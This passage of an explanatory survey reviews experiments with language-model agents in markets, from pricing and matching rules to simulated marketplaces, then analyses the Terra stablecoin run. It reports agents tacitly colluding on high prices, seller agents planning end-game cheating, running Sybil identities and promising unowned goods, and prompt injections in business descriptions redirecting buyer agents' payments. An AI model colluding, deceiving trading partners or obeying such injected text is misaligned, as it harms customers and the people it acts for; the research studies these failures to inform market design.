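Agents given the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted a run from an earlier point, after replacing the agent's notes with ones that advised against a price war. Prices were substantially higher. The agents also responded to a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

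The same theory suggests that making sellers impatient would lower prices, because impatient sellers have less to fear from a future price war. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. Giving the two sellers different prompts revealed a stronger check on high prices. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more, so each firm has some reason to choose that prompt.

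The effect persists with more capable models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

They also tried GPT-4 in the first-price auction of Banchio and Skrzypacz, where both bidders value the item equally. They used two versions of the bidders' instructions, which a seller never sees, that differed by one clause. One version reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each version, a bidder's average profit per auction was 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second. The seller received the rest of the value after both bidders' profits, about 77% with the first reminder and 99% with the second.

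After every auction, these bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. That information restored competition among the Q-learners, but the GPT-4 agents with the first reminder still often bid well below the item's value. Fish and colleagues did not run the auction without the information, so it may still have helped somewhat.

The software around the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, in effect a first-price auction that the lowest offer wins. Of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms, 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Language models that saw the full price history and named one price every period, as in the setup of Fish and colleagues, could keep prices high even in this market. When the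 models instead received a summary every 25 periods and replied with a probability for each possible price, prices fell towards the competitive level.

In some markets with one agent of each general type, the agent that saw the full history posted a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less. Both prices could then keep changing while staying above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examines only the prompts and the underlying models will miss part of the reason why prices stay above cost. A protocol designer would have the same problem, and would have to simulate many such arrangements without knowing which ones real participants will use.

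Using a mix of different models is not a dependable safeguard against collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents generally brought high prices down, but that pairing a large model with a small one could push them up, because the small one followed the large one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models left the average level of collusion unchanged and mainly affected which agent set the price and which one profited.

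### Matching rules

In all the pricing experiments and first-price auctions, an agent's best move depends on what the others do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* includes several rules under which it does not. In its labour-market version, five job seekers rank five companies, and a fixed procedure turns the rankings into matches.

Under deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, and so on until nobody is rejected. A job seeker loses nothing by trying for an unlikely first choice, because no place is final until the end. This makes the rule strategy-proof for job seekers. Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final immediately. A job seeker rejected by their first choice may find the place at their second choice already taken,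 so they may do better by ranking a safer company first.

The experiment used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, scenario and set of preferences. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. Nearly all the agents reported their true rankings under deferred acceptance and under random serial dictatorship, where participants choose in random order from what is left. They often misreported their rankings under the Boston mechanism, and this often got them a better match.

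For the two sets of preferences with comparable results from people, the models were truthful 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, and people about 55%. Deferred acceptance is meant to produce stable matches, in which no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they have. It did so in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When the agents negotiated freely with partners assigned at random in each round, the best combination produced stable matches in only 60% of trials.

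One strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, did worse. Each job seeker points to their favourite company and each company to its favourite job seeker. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, every job seeker in it gets the company they pointed to. Gemini's truthfulness under this rule was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that gives up strategy-proofness to give job seekers better matches. GPT-5.2, however, was usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under the modified rule.

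### Which guarantees survive

These experiments suggest that, when agents learn their strategies, a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do will be more reliable than one that holds only in equilibrium. This is plausible because under a strategy-proof rule each agent only has to find its own best action, while an equilibrium also requires every agent to have correct expectations about the others. One-off auctions provide some support. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all strayed further from the theoretical bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

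But agents may not bid their true values even when the auction's rules make that the best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Llama 3.1 8B almost never bid exactly its value, while Llama 4 Scout, another small model, did so in all 30 runs under the same rules. Information that should make no difference can also mislead agents. In *InfoBid* (2025), bidders in second-price auctions bid their estimated values when they had full information. When the auctioneer grouped the high-value bidders and told them an average value, many took it as their own, and they tended to underbid.

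How easily an agent can see that honest bidding is safe seems to matter a good deal. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares a sealed second-price auction with an ascending clock auction that has the same payment rule. In the clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Suppose Ann values the item at 10 and the clock stands at 6. She gains nothing if she leaves now, and the worst that can happen if she stays in until 10 is that she also gains nothing, so she can easily see that staying is safe.

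The comparison is harder with a sealed bid. A bid of 10 might gain her nothing, while a bid of 8 might gain her 7 if her rivals bid low. To see that 10 is still at least as good, she has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if participants can skip this step.

Values in the experiment ran from 0 to 49, and all four models underbid on average in the sealed auction:

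| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Plain explanations helped as well. When Zhu and colleagues told agents in a deferred-acceptance market that a rejection only sends their application to their next choice, the average error in their rankings fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts to plan ahead or to think about the opponents made decisions worse overall. The bidders' written plans were a poor guide to these effects, since bids improved without a matching improvement in the understanding shown in the plans. Designers should therefore measure what agents do and not rely on their explanations.

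Mistakes of this kind will probably become rarer as models improve. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made errors, and more capable ones were already close to truthful. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium in second-price auctions and in one-off first-price auctions. High prices in a repeated market, by contrast, are profitable for the agents that set them. Better reasoning gives those agents no reason to lower their prices, which may be why high prices persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

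Repetition also weakens the comparison between matching and pricing. The matching agents made one decision each, while the pricing agents met 300 times, so the difference in their behaviour may come from repetition rather than the kind of guarantee. Even if each round of a repeated second-price auction is strategy-proof, bidders could still take turns winning. The Q-learners lacked the memory to do this, but a language model that sees the last 100 rounds has it. Fish and colleagues ran their auction experiment only in the first-price format. Repeating it with second-price rules would show whether the guarantee protects the seller or the Q-learners simply could not exploit the repetition.

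## Simulated marketplaces of language-model agents

The agents in the pricing and matching experiments only had to name a price or submit a ranking, but a customer's agent in a real market also has to find sellers, question them and decide when to stop looking. Since late 2025, researchers have built simulated marketplaces in which language models do all of this with play money.

### How Magentic Marketplace works

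*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025. The market has two versions, one with restaurants and one with contractors. Every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent, each run by a language model.

The assistant searches a catalogue, which gives only names and short descriptions. It then messages the businesses that look promising, and they reply with text or a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant completes the purchase by paying for one of the proposals. Businesses cannot contact a customer first.

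A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $9 at such a restaurant gains her $13. Paying $9 at one without music loses her $9.

Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains. The optimum is the welfare if each customer bought from the cheapest business that met all their requirements. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

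### More options, worse purchases

In one condition, where the market gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. The assistants still had to ask about prices and amenities, so the conversations between agents evidently worked.

Welfare was lower with an ordinary keyword search, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

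Bansal and colleagues then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. A perfectly rational buyer could ignore the extra results, so welfare should not fall. In the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may be a poor guide to how the model performs with more reasoning.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply first. This would hurt their purchases because the assistants mostly didn't wait for better proposals.

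### The advantage of the first proposal

When several proposals arrived in sequence, assistants chose the first in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. The advantage was smallest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models' choices.

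The usual simulated buyer models would not produce this effect. A buyer who picks the best offer ignores the order in which offers arrived. In a logit model, where better offers are more likely to be chosen, three identical offers each win a third of the time.

Economists also have models of buyers who see offers one at a time, and such a buyer may stop early if waiting is costly. Suppose each price is equally likely to lie anywhere between $10 and $20. A buyer who already has an offer at price p can expect one more offer to save her

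(p − 10)² / 20

dollars on average. With $15 in hand, that is $1.25, so she waits unless waiting costs more. She would accept every possible first offer only if waiting cost at least $5, half the whole range of prices. In Magentic Marketplace, waiting costs the customer nothing.

For sellers, the effect makes speed more valuable than quality. Suppose a restaurant sells a meal for $12 that costs it $8 to make. If the first proposal wins 90% of the time and the second wins 5%, the restaurant expects to earn $3.60 per request by replying first and $0.20 by replying second, so it should be willing to pay up to $3.40 per request to be first. Cutting its price by $1 when it replies second lowers its expected profit to $0.15, because the buyer hardly looks at the offer. Spending $1 on better ingredients has the same result. The fastest restaurant can raise its price until buyers start to refuse.

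The experiment does not measure how much quality buyers would give up. In the test of search positions, the three businesses were identical. If the competing proposals were identical too, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first one. Welfare fell when lists were longer, which suggests, but only indirectly, that buyers do lose something by choosing hastily.

Most models can compare offers shown side by side. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models made 3,600 choices among hotels shown together. Twenty-three responded to the hotels' features, and the other five, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. A marketplace might therefore weaken the first-proposal effect by holding all proposals for a fixed period and then delivering them together in random order. Neither study tested this.

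The closest follow-up with 2026 models is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026. A buyer's agent bargains with a single seller for up to ten rounds, and the seller always opens with a price above the buyer's limit. The score is the share of the available gain that the buyer keeps. If the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a deal at $98 scores 0.05.

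GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored at or near zero. GPT-4.1 hardly bargained in 95% of the tasks. The three newer models bargained diligently but still got a poor price in about 90% of the tasks. The newer models no longer seem to accept a price just because it came first, but their customers gained almost nothing from the extra effort. The benchmark has only one seller, so it can't test whether these models would wait for a second proposal.

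The first offer can also affect prices when nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied markets in which buyers and sellers both post prices. Later offers clustered around the first one, even when they came from the other side of the market and did not have to match or improve on it.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses manipulate their descriptions. They compared an honest description with five manipulated ones, which used invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that imitates an instruction to the model. In the stronger injection, the business declared an emergency and claimed that the other restaurants were under investigation.

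Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often redirected every payment to the manipulating business. Invented awards and reviews also increased payments to that business from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

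A protocol designer cannot choose which model a customer uses, so the results for weaker models matter even if the newest ones resist manipulation. Sellers may also target customers with weak agents, since one description can reach all of them without extra work.

### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

In Magentic Marketplace, the market did not change in response to each customer's purchase. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, May 2026) studied what happens to a market over time. In its first scenario, "The Crash", five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. A language model runs each firm and decides every day how much stock to buy and what price to charge. About 30 scripted customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms.

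Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit of stock, $2 a day in overheads, and a 5% tax on cash. A firm that runs out of money leaves for good.

The outcome depended on the model. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. Typically, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged about 1.9 times the unit cost. These figures come from only three runs per model, with 15 firms per model in total.

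Karten and colleagues found that markets became less stable when customers compared more firms. Simple counting helps explain this. If all five prices differ and every firm has enough stock, the expected daily sales are:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

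Undercutting gains nothing with customers who see only one firm, because they buy there whatever the price, but customers who see all five buy only from the cheapest. If firms pay the tax daily, as the paper's profit formula implies, a firm with no sales uses up its $500 in about 51 days. Four of the five firms can therefore fail even if the cheapest one charges well above cost, unless the firms take turns being cheapest. We can work out this danger without a simulation, but only a simulation could show that one model avoided it and two others did not.

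Karten and colleagues tried to reduce bankruptcies by prompting some firms to act as "stabilizing firms", which never sell below cost and don't match competitors' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept the bankruptcy rate at 20% or lower for every model. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of firms still failed in the Gemini and GPT markets with three stabilizing firms, and the rate in the Gemini market fell to 7% only when all five were stabilizing. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed even when all of them had the stabilizing prompt.

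Fish and colleagues instead found that prices stayed too high. Their two sellers could consult a much longer history than the five firms in Agent Bazaar, which saw only their own last three days. A firm with such a short record may struggle to connect today's low prices with its own earlier price cut, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

### One seller with many identities

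In the second scenario, "The Lemon Market", twelve sellers and twelve buyers trade used cars over 50 rounds. One dishonest party controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. These Sybil identities sell only cars in poor condition, but use varied writing styles to advertise them as better ones. A car in poor condition is worth $5,000 to a buyer, and one in mint condition sells for $42,500 to $50,000, so a buyer who mistakes the first for the second can lose about $40,000.

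Buyers rate each seller after a purchase, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a false identity's reputation falls below 0.3, its owner replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8, so the fraud can continue even if buyers soon detect it.

The buyers, run by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, avoided most of the fraud. False sellers received under 5% of revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. Honest sellers also suffered, because bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers grew more suspicious. Part of that drop may be because there were only three honest sellers instead of nine.

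False identities ended with reputations of 0.4 to 0.5 and honest sellers with nearly perfect ones, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Prompting Gemini buyers to check the price and reputation against the description cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% when half the sellers were false identities. Buyers' average losses fell from large to almost nothing.

### Economic alignment and model size

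Karten and colleagues call an agent economically aligned if it helps keep a market stable and protects people in it from exploitation and fraud. Their Economic Alignment Score combines results from both scenarios:

EAS = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − σ) + d(1 − φ) + m + p]

Here b is the share of firms that go bankrupt, σ is price volatility, d is the share of false sellers that the agent detects, φ is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, m is the market survival rate, and p is the agent's profit. Each of the four parts is scored relative to the best agent in the comparison, so adding a new model can change the other models' scores.

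| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, after market training | 9 billion | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 | 405 billion | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5, before market training | 9 billion | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 | 405 billion | 0.18 |

Size did not predict the score among the 20 models. The clearest example is the two Hermes models, which are the same size but lie near opposite ends of the table. A designer therefore can't assume that a market will become safer as its participants adopt larger models.

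The top model started as an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model. Karten and colleagues trained it by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in many simulated markets, adjusting only about 1.3% of its parameters. The other participants were fixed copies of the original model, and the markets became harder as the trained model improved.

In the price-war scenario, its stability score rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same market also rose, from zero to 68%. In the used-car market, detection of false sellers rose only from 88% to 92%, though the trained buyer faced about seven of them by the end instead of three. It was also cautious, buying from honest sellers in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

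The improvement shows that a small model can learn this behaviour, but the score is high partly because the training rewarded much the same things that the score measures, in the same two markets. Karten and colleagues note that they did not test the model against agents that keep adapting. The score also leaves out the price customers pay. A cartel that kept all five firms in business while charging twice their cost would do well on stability, survival and profit, and the price in the trained firm's market settled near $2 for a product that cost the firms $1.

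### Reputation, warranties and financial pressure

Agent Bazaar changed the agents to make fraud less harmful. A platform can also change its rules to make lying unprofitable. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TruthMarketTwin, a simulation in which GPT-4o plays all the buyers and sellers.

Each seller chooses whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them. The platform fixes the prices. A seller who advertises honestly earns $4 from selling a high-quality product and $1 from selling a low-quality one. If the seller advertises a low-quality product as high-quality, the seller earns $6 from the sale and the buyer loses $4. Under the first set of rules, only buyers' ratings discourage false advertising.

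The second set adds a voluntary warranty. Sellers deposit $8 to attach one to a product they advertise as high-quality. The buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and receives the deposit if the claim was false, in which case the seller loses $2 on the sale instead of gaining $6. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, lying under warranty earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once q exceeds 25%. Sellers can still lie without a warranty, so the scheme also needs buyers to distrust products that lack one.

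Averages over five runs were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%. Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. With ratings only, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% intended to return under a new identity. The sellers committed far less fraud than these stated plans suggest.

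Lei and colleagues then put the sellers under financial pressure by sending them messages about higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. With warranties, deceptive sales averaged zero under the higher fees, one in the debt crisis and eight in the price war, where the average with ratings only was 9.8. The counts varied widely between runs, so the price-war result suggests that warranties can fail under pressure but doesn't establish it. With ratings only, deception was much lower than in the earlier runs without pressure, but sellers could also talk to each other in these runs and not in the earlier ones, so the results don't show whether pressure makes sellers more or less honest.

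Newer models also make false promises. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran second-hand markets with 100 agents, then tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as 20 of the traders for a simulated week. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so sellers could promise it to several buyers. With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to do this, more often under deadlines. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' completed deals in which the item was missing or its condition overstated rose from 15% to 33%, and to 56% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers never had.

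Another possible remedy is a neutral intermediary. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a barter market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, where a trader could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Under mediation, agents can hand a trade to the platform, which carries it out on terms chosen by vote. This rule held up best as hostile traders joined. Ng and Shen then refined the hostile traders' prompts six times, and the strongest attack reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3%.

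### What would change on a blockchain

In each of these markets, a central program rather than a blockchain keeps the accounts and applies the rules. Some of the results should still carry over to blockchains, because they also make identities easy to create and payments automatic.

The fraud in Agent Bazaar would be at least as easy on Ethereum, where opening an account is free. The simulated fraudster controlled only sellers, but on a blockchain the same person could also open buyer accounts, purchase from their own sellers and leave good ratings, paying little beyond gas and any marketplace fee. Because an agent with a wallet can pay automatically, it can act on a hasty choice or a hidden instruction, as the assistants in Magentic Marketplace did, before its owner notices.

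Smart contracts could prevent some of the other failures. If both sides of a trade are tokens, a contract can exchange them in a single step or cancel the trade. A seller then can't complete a sale of a token it doesn't have, or take payment without delivering. This doesn't help with a used phone, and a contract holding a warranty deposit can't inspect the phone. In TruthMarketTwin, the platform always has access to the true quality, but on a blockchain somebody would have to report it, and a seller could try to bribe that person.

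The simulations also leave out public pending transactions. Proposals in Magentic Marketplace are private messages, so a rival cannot copy one before it arrives. If sellers posted proposals as Ethereum transactions, a rival could see a pending one, copy it and pay a higher tip to be placed ahead of it. If the buyer takes the first proposal, the rival wouldn't need to offer a lower price. Much of the $3.40 that the restaurant in the earlier example would pay for speed could then go to the block's producer.

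Payments would also be harder to reverse. Bansal and colleagues mention refunds as something the operator of their market could add later, but a blockchain payment is final unless the contract provides for a refund from the start. A designer who discovers the first-proposal effect after launch may therefore be unable to help customers who have already paid.

Finally, these markets have no composable contracts, meaning contracts that can call one another. A firm in Agent Bazaar has only its $500 and whatever it earns, and it closes when the money runs out. A firm on a blockchain could borrow against its tokens to keep a price war going, and its collapse could leave bad debt in a lending protocol outside the market.

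## Runs: the Terra stablecoin and simulated depositors

A lending protocol or a stablecoin can fail even when its investments are sound if enough people withdraw their money at once because they expect others to. In May 2022, such a run destroyed Terra, a blockchain network whose tokens had been worth about $50 billion. Its founders had argued mathematically that its stablecoins could survive an almost total loss of demand, and they had also run simulations.

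### One bank with two equilibria

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard analysis of runs in 1983. In their model, people can withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank has put most of the money into long-term assets that it can sell early only at a loss.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors, who have 1 unit each. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 units of assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Depositors can withdraw and get 1, or wait and get 1.114 if the bank survives.

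Suppose the depositors all decide once, at the same moment. If the other 14 stay, a depositor gets 1.114 by staying and 1 by leaving, so she stays. If the other 14 leave, the bank can raise only 1.125 + 0.85 × 15.075 = 13.94 by selling everything. That is less than the 14 it owes them, so she gets nothing if she stays. If she leaves too, the average payment is 0.93. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both equilibria.

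The tipping point is also easy to calculate. After withdrawals of x, the bank can still pay everyone else in full if

1.131 × (15.075 − (x − 1.125)/0.85) ≥ 1.114 × (15 − x)

which holds up to x = 8.48. The bank survives if eight depositors leave but not if nine do.

The model alone does not determine which equilibrium will occur. In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar note that runs in this kind of model can be "sunspot phenomena", set off by an event unrelated to the bank's health. In later models, depositors have private and public information about the bank, and bad public news can prompt them all to withdraw at the same time.

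To predict what a depositor will do, we have to assume something about what she expects the others to do. If she has no idea and treats every number of departures from 0 to 14 as equally likely, she can expect about 0.90 from staying and just under 1 from leaving, so she should leave. If she is confident that no more than eight others will leave, she should stay.

### How Terra's two tokens worked

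Terra's main stablecoin was TerraUSD, or UST. The protocol would always exchange 1 UST for $1 worth of Luna, the network's other token, and vice versa. By design, no dollars or other outside assets backed UST.

Suppose UST trades at $0.95 and Luna at $80. A trader buys 1 UST for $0.95 and sends it to the protocol, which destroys it and creates 0.0125 Luna for her. She sells the Luna for $1 and makes 5 cents. Purchases like hers push up the price of UST, and destroying the UST reduces its supply. When UST trades above $1, traders can profit by doing the opposite, which creates more UST.

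Luna's holders bear the cost, because every redemption creates new Luna and dilutes theirs. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) reports that before the collapse there was $18.7 billion of UST, and that Luna was worth $20 billion in total at $80 each, which implies 250 million Luna. The table shows the effect of redeeming $1 billion of UST at different Luna prices. Each row starts with 250 million Luna and assumes that the redemption doesn't change Luna's total value.

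| Luna price before | Total value of Luna | New Luna created | Increase in supply | Luna price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 billion | 12.5 million | 5% | $76.19 |
| $20 | $5 billion | 50 million | 20% | $16.67 |
| $4 | $1 billion | 250 million | 100% | $2.00 |
| $1 | $250 million | 1 billion | 400% | $0.20 |

A redemption that barely moves Luna's price when it trades at $80 wipes out most of that price when it trades at $1. Each fall in price makes the next redemption more damaging, which gives Luna's holders a reason to sell before the redemptions happen.

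This spiral is not inevitable. Liu and colleagues compare UST to a bond that its owner can convert into shares. A redemption creates new Luna, but it also cancels a claim on the system. If investors had already accounted for that claim, Luna's total value in the first row would rise to $21 billion and its price would stay at $80. The spiral is a danger when investors ignore the claim, or when they hold Luna mostly because they expect its price to rise.

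The peg can fail even when investors are careful. *Can Stablecoins be Stable?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes an equilibrium in which a stablecoin of this type holds its price only while demand for it keeps growing. The peg can absorb small shocks, but it fails when the protocol has to take back more stablecoins than the total value of its other token can cover.

### Terra's proof and its simulations

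Terra made its case in *Terra Stability Analysis*, an undated paper that cites share prices from May 2018. The paper calls the system solvent if the value of Luna, plus any cash reserve, is at least as large as the fall in demand for Terra's stablecoins. Luna's holders received the network's transaction fees, so the paper values Luna as a multiple of those fees:

value of Luna = f × S × V × m

Here f is the fee rate, S the supply of stablecoins, V the number of times each coin changes hands in a year, and m the multiple of yearly earnings that investors will pay. If all stablecoin holders want to cash out and there is no cash reserve, Luna's total value has to be at least S, so f × V × m must be at least 1.

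The paper assumes that V is 10 and m is 5, the multiple at which American Express traded at the bottom of the 2008 financial crisis. A 2% fee is then just enough, since 0.02 × 10 × 5 = 1. Terra concluded that it had "proven that Terra remains solvent under the harshest market conditions".

The arithmetic is right, but it uses the fees that Terra earned before demand fell. Suppose people hold $1 billion of stablecoins, spend $10 billion a year with them and pay $200 million in fees, so Luna is worth $1 billion. If 90% of the users leave, fees drop to $20 million. At the same multiple of fees, Luna is worth $100 million, but the protocol has to redeem $900 million of stablecoins. With a 2% fee, the condition fails as soon as demand falls by more than half, unless investors expect the users to come back.

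The fee was also too high for the network Terra later described. Its white paper of April 2019, *Terra Money: Stability and Adoption*, set a default fee of 0.1% and a maximum of 1%. Under the same assumptions, Luna would be worth 5% of the stablecoin supply at the default fee and 50% at the maximum.

The analysis treats smaller falls in demand as random. It assumes that each large merchant has some chance p of dropping Terra in a given year, independently of the others. With n merchants, the share that leaves then typically varies by

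√(p(1 − p)/n)

around its average, so demand becomes steadier as more merchants join. For the third year, the analysis assumes $60 billion of transactions, which implies about 60 merchants, and a p of 10%. The typical variation is 3.9 percentage points. Terra took 21% as the largest fall to expect in that year and planned to cut its cash reserve from 100% to 20% of the supply. For the fifth year it expected a fall of at most 11% and planned a reserve of 10%, after which it would stop adding to the reserve and start spending it.

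These figures depend on whether the merchants decide independently. If 60 merchants each decide separately, the chance that more than half leave in one year is less than one in a trillion. If either all of them leave or none do, the chance is 10%. The average number of departures is the same in both cases. Even with a modest correlation of 0.2 between their decisions, the share of merchants leaving would typically vary by more than 13 percentage points, however many merchants joined.

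Terra listed simulation as future work in that paper and reported some simulations in the white paper. The white paper's example covers ten years, including a recession that wipes out 93% of transactions over three years. Every week, the protocol adjusts its fees and the rate at which it destroys Luna to keep the reward per Luna growing smoothly. If the reward halves, for example, the fee roughly doubles. In the simulation, rewards grew steadily and fees averaged less than 0.5%.

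This test puts the reward rule under severe stress but hardly tests the peg. The modellers supplied the path of transactions, so no simulated holder could decide to leave, and the recession took years. The test also measured the reward per Luna rather than the price of a stablecoin.

The Terra stablecoin was put through at least one other test. *An Event Study on the May 2022 Stablecoin Market Crash* (Yip, 2022) lists a 2019 stress test by Nicholas Platias and Marco Di Maggio, who wrote the white paper with two others. They tested the stablecoin in scenarios generated by geometric Brownian motion, the same kind of random process that Gauntlet used for the price of ether.

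Terra's founders knew about the danger in general terms. An early draft of the white paper warned that without full reserves, a peg holds only while loyal holders' belief outweighs that of defectors, and that a determined attack "can bring it to its knees". Terra's remedy was a full reserve of decentralised assets, but the main reserve was Luna, whose value depended on the same belief.

### The run of May 2022

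By 2022, Terra's users were no longer mainly the merchants considered in the stability analysis. Liu and colleagues reconstruct what happened from blockchain and exchange records. Terra's developers had launched Anchor, a savings protocol that paid 19.5% a year on UST deposits. Borrowers' interest did not cover these payments, and by April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. The community voted to lower the rate gradually from 1 May. Luna had been falling since its 5 April peak of $119.18.

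On 7 May, two large accounts withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor. The price of UST slipped, and other depositors withdrew too. Withdrawals accelerated late on 9 May, around the time Luna's total value fell to that of the outstanding UST, and UST dropped to $0.75. Liu and colleagues point out that investors who priced Luna carefully would have no special reason to react at that point. It seems to have mattered because many investors used it as a simple sign that Luna could no longer cover UST. By the end of 13 May, UST was worth less than $0.20.

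Although all investors could see the same blockchain, the larger and more sophisticated ones left first and withdrew most of their money. Many small holders bought UST on 8 and 9 May, when the price seemed to be steadying below $1, and lost heavily.

The exchange between the tokens also worked less smoothly than promised in the white paper. Calandra, Rossi and colleagues explain in *Making Algorithmic Stablecoins More Stable* that the protocol discouraged exchanges by giving people less Luna for their UST the more UST others had recently exchanged. Liu and colleagues found that fees and the uncertain price of Luna seem to have deterred most Anchor depositors from using the exchange, so they sold their UST on the market instead. Users still exchanged $4.65 billion of UST between 7 and 13 May. By the end of the collapse, the supply of Luna had grown from about 340 million to 6.5 trillion, according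 to figures that Calandra and colleagues cite.

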